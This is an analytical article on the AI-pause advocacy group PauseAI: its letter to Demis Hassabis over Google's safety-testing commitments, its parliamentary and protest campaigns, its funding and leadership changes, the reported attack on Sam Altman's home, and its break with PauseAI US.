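PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I and the letter of commitment VIII. The distinction is fair, because "as appropriate" in commitment I leaves a company free to decide that it does not need AISI. Commitment VIII is clearer, although it sets no deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that companies could withhold sufficiently commercially sensitive information from the public. That exception seems unlikely to cover AISI's involvement, which Google later disclosed to a magazine. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments.

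### The open letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on 29 August 2025, after volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The letter called on Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to give a timetable for future safety reports, and to state who tests each model and when.

TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories. The list in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since reached 63:

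| Office | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords, including two bishops | 22 |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 |

The peers included the former defence secretary Des Browne. But the 14 MPs made up only about 2% of the House of Commons, and just three belonged to Labour, the governing party. The signatories asked only for transparency, so signing is not evidence that they supported a pause.

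Some people who worry about AI thought PauseAI was wrong to target Google. One critic argued that Meta and xAI published much less about their tests than Google, and that most of the danger comes from models a company uses internally before release. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. Other defenders of the letter argued that few people knew about Google's lapse, while Meta and xAI already had poor reputations on safety. The critic then accepted that Google had not fully kept these particular commitments, but did not think they mattered much.

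### Did the campaign change Gemini 3?

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, less than three months after the letter. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* said that AISI had received early access.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First safety report | 22 days after release | Available at launch |
| AISI's access | After release | Early access |
| Outside testers named | To TIME, five months after release | In the launch announcement |

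Google only partly met PauseAI's demands. The announcement gave neither dates for the outside tests nor a timetable for reports on later models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the outside testers evaluated an earlier version, which Google judged not materially different in capability. PauseAI concluded that Google had "mostly stuck to" its commitments.

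PauseAI introduced that verdict with the words "Following our protest and open letter", and Miller has also noted the sequence. The sequence does not prove that the campaign caused the change, and there are other good explanations. Fortune had reported in April that Google gave AISI earlier Gemini models, so early access to Gemini 3 Pro may have been a return to normal cooperation. Journalists had been asking about the missing report for months before the letter. New duties for developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August. In December Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with AISI, which the two had probably been discussing for some time.

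PauseAI has a stronger claim to a smaller success, Google's disclosure of AISI's role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came only when TIME was covering the letter. The letter probably also added to the pressure over Gemini 3, but there is no public evidence of how much.

### The UK Parliament and ASML

In October 2025 PauseAI UK showed MPs a documentary by Michaël Trazzi about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Britain had delayed its own AI bill, and PauseAI wanted MPs to know what kind of industry lobbying to expect.

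PauseAI UK then proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in December. It sent all MPs a memo and drafted some of the speeches, and several MPs who had signed the letter took part. The debate was in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. MPs raise issues there but do not vote on legislation, so the debate could bring PauseAI attention and contacts but could not produce a law.

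The chapter later used those contacts to seek an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, so that AISI would be told about attacks that use AI in new ways. It also began campaigning for a law on developers' liability. Both requests are much smaller than a pause. PauseAI UK argues that they make AI somewhat safer and earn the group credibility with politicians, while its name keeps the main demand in view.

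PauseAI called its next company protest for 13 December in Amsterdam, against ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. It demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that an independent Dutch regulator check this. According to PauseAI, ASML had already blocked some exports on national security grounds and could shut down machines remotely.

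ASML was a logical target because PauseAI's proposed treaty relies on the chip supply chain. But ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, which do not train frontier models. Promises from these chipmakers would have little effect unless they imposed the same condition on the companies that buy their chips, and those companies imposed it on AI developers. A single firm could hardly enforce that without government help.

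### The London march and the growth of protests

In late February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. PauseAI calls it the largest protest devoted to AI safety so far.

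Pull the Plug campaigns on the present harms of AI and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. Many marchers told Transformer about data centres, water use or the theft of artists' work. PauseAI UK reports that the two groups had equal numbers, which would mean about 150 of its own.

Miller says attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months, "(very) roughly". Growth from about 20 people in London in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026 implies a doubling every five and a half months, or just over seven months counting only PauseAI's half of the march. But the press also reported about 20 people in February 2025, so there was no visible growth for the first nine months, and part of the later jump came from a partner organisation. These counts are too few and too rough to show that the growth is exponential.

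PauseAI UK hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster. Even at Miller's rate, that would take a long time:

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) ≈ 11.7 doublings

11.7 × 7 months ≈ 82 months, or nearly seven years

That would be late 2032. Fournes and da Rui want the movement to reach critical mass in two to three years. On the same trend, protests would by then draw roughly 3,000 to 11,000 people. PauseAI UK's scenario for a million marchers therefore also includes a serious AI accident that frightens the public. The chapter's steady growth would matter mainly because organisers would already be in place when the accident happened.

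PauseAI UK's other scenario has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency ready to write to their MP and ask for meetings. Twenty in each of the 650 constituencies would be 13,000, but either number is much more plausible than a million.

### Doubts about building a movement

Some people in AI safety think public opinion has little influence on decisions about frontier AI and prefer private diplomacy. Fournes and da Rui answer that an organised public changes what is politically feasible. They concede that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but argue that governments and companies have much stronger reasons to continue with AI. This may be right, but those reasons also make governments harder for a movement to sway.

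The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a pause would do more good later, when AI is more dangerous, and that campaigners should first use their political capital on measures such as government supervision of developers. He was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers, which is what PauseAI wants. Elmore responds that a pause at any date requires people to start asking now, because the idea gains support as it becomes familiar.

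The movement also risks drifting from its purpose or polarising the public. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Critics fear that such a coalition will end up fighting image generators, or supporting rules that protect the largest companies from competition. PauseAI replies that every chapter must keep to shared positions and that volunteers bring conversations back to catastrophic risk. But PauseAI causes some of this drift itself by recruiting through other concerns. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" used fears about employment to start conversations about extinction.

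PauseAI treats nonviolence as an absolute rule and promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

One critic thought a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI and Anthropic "suck" and that Hassabis was "reckless" made campaigners look juvenile and put off people whose help they needed. Defenders replied that "reckless" is mild for a protest chant. PauseAI says its demonstrations are meant to show how many people care and how seriously, and its British chapter aims for a measured tone. PauseAI US, however, openly favours "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", and many people who hear it will not know that PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI.

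## How the leadership and structure changed

People confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US because the network grew as campaigners founded their own groups under a shared name. Volunteers did most of the coordinating. PauseAI Global appointed paid leaders at the end of 2025, and nine months later it publicly disowned the leadership of PauseAI US.

### Volunteer teams and a Dutch foundation

Volunteer teams ran the international work in 2024. According to PauseAI, its founder, Joep Meindertsma, ran the social media team, and other volunteers led teams for press work, project management and welcoming newcomers. One team leader was Guido Reichstadter, who later co-founded Stop AI. The head of the welcoming team appears as "Maxime Fournier", probably a misspelling of Maxime Fournes, who later became chief executive.

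Each team had its own leader, Discord channel and shared folder. A newcomer had a one-to-one call with a volunteer, then joined a local group, started one, or picked a team. National groups decided their own strategy, and their leaders met regularly to coordinate. According to PauseAI, most of these groups had their own website, social media accounts and legal entity.

Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, was founded on 13 February 2024 and has been a registered charity since that day, so donations to it are tax-deductible. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists three unpaid board members: Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. The foundation's first financial year ran until the end of 2025, with an annual report due within six months.

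Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, set up PauseAI US as a separate organisation. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she says that after the open letter of March 2023 she saw an approach nobody was trying. She expected to spend most of her time protesting against companies in San Francisco. By mid-2026 she had moved to Washington because the organisation's main work had become helping constituents talk to their representatives, as she told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

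### The first large donations and paid posts

Both organisations depended on a few donors. In 2024 Greg Colbourn, who had founded a residence for people working on effective altruist projects, gave PauseAI US and PauseAI Global a combined $180,000. He wrote that such efforts were "pretty much the only way" people would survive the next five to ten years. When a reader objected, he put the probability of that at about 80%.

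In September 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and called it the start of a new phase. The grant would pay for a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. PauseAI also pointed out that AI lobbyists planned to spend more than $100 million against regulation. The institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries when it announced the grant, and chapters in about 15 by the end of the year.

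In November 2025 Transformer still described Meindertsma as the head of the international group. In December PauseAI named Fournes chief executive, and Meindertsma remained chairman of the board. The announcement praised Fournes's record in France but did not say why Meindertsma stepped back from daily leadership. The grant allowed PauseAI to hire staff, but it does not explain the change of leader either.

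Fournes had been a machine learning engineer. He became worried about AI after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, took a sabbatical, and joined PauseAI in November 2023. The French chapter grew quickly under him. The French press published about 30 articles on its protests, and many of his podcast appearances passed 100,000 views. Clémence Peyrot, who had run campaigns for an animal advocacy organisation, took over the chapter.

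### Who decides in the federation

Since the change, a paid executive team has set PauseAI Global's strategy and allocated its resources. Fournes is responsible for strategy, governance, the budget and the main external relationships. Irina Tavera, the organising director, supports the chapters and runs campaigns, and Jonathan Moody is in charge of communications. A supervisory board oversees the team. Volunteers sit on an advisory council, but the executive team makes the decisions.

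A charter of 26 March 2026 sets out what the groups below PauseAI Global may do. PauseAI (2026) describes a local group as an informal gathering of people in a city or country. A chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can sustain campaigns and maintain a core team. Chapters get more support than local groups and, in return, take on more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

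| Matter | Volunteer network | Federation from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International work | Leaders of volunteer teams | Paid executive team |
| National strategy | National groups | Chapters, with "significant local autonomy" |
| Oversight of national leaders | Regular meetings among themselves | The organising director manages them |
| New local groups | A volunteer could start one after an introductory call | A country lead or the organising director must approve access to resources and a listing on the website |
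| Money | The foundation's board | The executive team allocates it, though the board still formally manages the foundation's funds |

The charter includes a promise to respect the "sovereignty" of groups and chapters, but their directors report to a manager at PauseAI Global. How independent a chapter is in practice probably depends on who funds it. A chapter with its own legal entity and donors can refuse an instruction much more easily than one whose salaries come from PauseAI Global.

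Until recently, PauseAI UK was a division of PauseAI Global, which paid all its costs, about £100,000 a year. Under the federal model, chapters are to raise their own money, and PauseAI Global could support the British chapter only until the end of June 2026. As of that month, PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 from individuals since publishing its appeal for donations, enough to cover roughly 18 days of costs.

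### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also tried to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon found that he had used PauseAI's Discord server.

PauseAI confirmed that the suspect had joined its public server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting there after receiving a firm yes, several months before the attack.

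Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. Membership is loosely defined in a network that people can enter by joining a chat server, but he posted little there. PauseAI says the server gets about 100 messages a day, so he would have written roughly one in every 2,000 over two years. Elmore told Goldman that he had gone no further in PauseAI US's onboarding and had no official role. She stressed that the server was global and separate from her organisation's own channels.

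Whether the movement's message influenced him is speculation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She cited a documentary in which Elmore stresses how little time is left, but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. This could happen, but she offered no evidence that it had happened to this man.

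Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate it. He thought that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and, in fringe cases, violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the related argument that continuing to organise gives people an alternative to violence.

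PauseAI took the same view in its statement, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. It acknowledged that some frightened people had lost faith in democracy and said it offered them a lawful way to act. It also rejected personal attacks on the people building AI on ethical grounds, not because such attacks might fail. The statement did not mention PauseAI US, but five months later PauseAI applied the same principle to its leaders.

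### Funding runs short

In mid-2026 Fournes and da Rui appealed for money in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. They said that PauseAI, not counting PauseAI US, had operated for three years on less than $600,000 and would run out of funds in October. Fournes compared this with the $17 million that the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024 alone. PauseAI US was also small but apparently better funded. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore said it had a budget of $440,000 and three staff, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026.

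A volunteer asked Fournes whether local organisers knew that the central staff might soon be gone. Fournes replied that the public appeal was a way of telling them, though he did not want to demoralise people unnecessarily. He had just heard of a donation that should fund two more months, and he expected to find the rest of the money. If he failed, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers.

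The donation should have moved the deadline to about December. Campaigning did not stop in October, since the French chapter marched through Paris in mid-November, but a chapter can march without paid international staff. It is unclear whether PauseAI Global has secured enough money for 2027. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* on 25 November that grassroots groups were still very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety.

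Fournes and da Rui devoted one sentence of their appeal to PauseAI US, describing it as a distinct organisation with different leaders and a different approach. One reader replied that donors could not judge PauseAI Global without knowing more about its history with PauseAI US. Da Rui promised a fuller account.

### The break with PauseAI US

By early September Fournes had emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US, but that he looked forward to working with supporters in the United States. Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, quoted and argued over the email in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

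He objected mainly to attacks on people's character, which he considered incompatible with the group's commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI would condemn harmful actions, he wrote, but "we do not make humans the problem". He also thought people in the AI safety community were beginning to change their minds about a pause, and he wanted to make that easy. PauseAI says its code of conduct for protesters already banned verbal aggression and derogatory remarks.

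Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for an AI company or to defend one. She wrote on X that there is no right way to tell people who do so, because they do not want to hear that they are doing wrong. She told Shapira that nobody serious about safety could work at Anthropic, and she called one researcher who had joined the company a sellout. She bases her view on the companies' power over safety researchers, who now either work for them or need their permission to study the models. She therefore thinks governments must take control before technical work can be trusted.

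Many people who disliked Elmore's conduct also disliked PauseAI's reason for rejecting it. One commenter called it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, since people have to judge one another's character to cooperate. Campaigners who say a company cannot be trusted to keep its promises are also judging character. The chant that Demis Hassabis was "reckless" could refer to the man or to his decisions.

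Another commenter suggested a better rule, under which an organisation states facts it can check, such as a broken commitment, and leaves judgements of character to individuals. PauseAI had roughly followed this rule in its letter to Hassabis. But one commenter reported that Elmore sees her own posts as representing PauseAI US. If so, the rule would not have settled the dispute.

### Does condemnation change minds?

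One critic summarised Elmore's practical case: there is an emergency, people easily ignore polite criticism, an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public condemnation attracts donors and recruits. Her defenders added that by going further than anyone else, she makes it easier for others to criticise AI developers. One of them cited the radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look more reasonable, but admitted to not having studied the research.

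The critic answered that similar condemnation had not worked well in animal advocacy. The evidence on donations is also ambiguous. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, apparently by Elmore, tells effective altruists to be ashamed of their complicity. One of its readers reported giving $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of the writer's earlier posts. But the posts the reader named were arguments for public advocacy and a pause, so the donation is little evidence of whether shaming people works.

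The drawbacks are easier to see, though the evidence is individual accounts. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK after assuming that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. An AI safety advocate said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he had meant as a joke, though another reader thought she had read the post in the most natural way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change its name. He was not a neutral judge, because Elmore had publicly criticised him too.

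PauseAI US still has admirers. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), by a participant in its Washington conference, praises the event and calls for more work like it. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, objected to Elmore's habit of psychoanalysing her opponents but credited her with bringing out uncomfortable truths.

The sharpest argument was about punishment. Elmore had written that if an AI disaster finally persuaded the world to act, those responsible might face something like the Nuremberg trials, even if they had broken no existing law. Critics saw this as a threat of retroactive punishment that would end any cooperation with safety researchers inside the companies and give people who might otherwise quit a reason to keep fighting. A defender of trials replied that a court is the civilised alternative to violence, but wanted prosecutors to rely on existing laws, such as those against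 reckless endangerment. This proposal, much milder than Elmore's, avoids the objection about retroactive law but does not answer the one about cooperation.

Some commenters suspected that money was a reason for the break. One claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, had refused to support PauseAI because the fund would not pay for advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, even a fictional character's joke. The commenter, whose account does not come from the fund, guessed that this had made PauseAI Global too cautious. Another expected PauseAI US to lose donors too. PauseAI had already stated its objection to personal attacks in April, so it did not invent the principle to justify the break, but it was also about to run out of money, which gave it a financial reason to act on that principle.

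A radical group and a moderate one can help each other only if the public can tell them apart, and PauseAI had itself made that harder. In September 2025 it counted American volunteers' calls to senators among the movement's achievements, and in early 2026 it still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. One commenter proposed that she hand over the name PauseAI US and start a more combative organisation under another name. Others thought PauseAI Global should change its own name, the only one it controlled. But PauseAI UK regards the PauseAI name as a crucial asset because it helps people who become worried about AI find the group.
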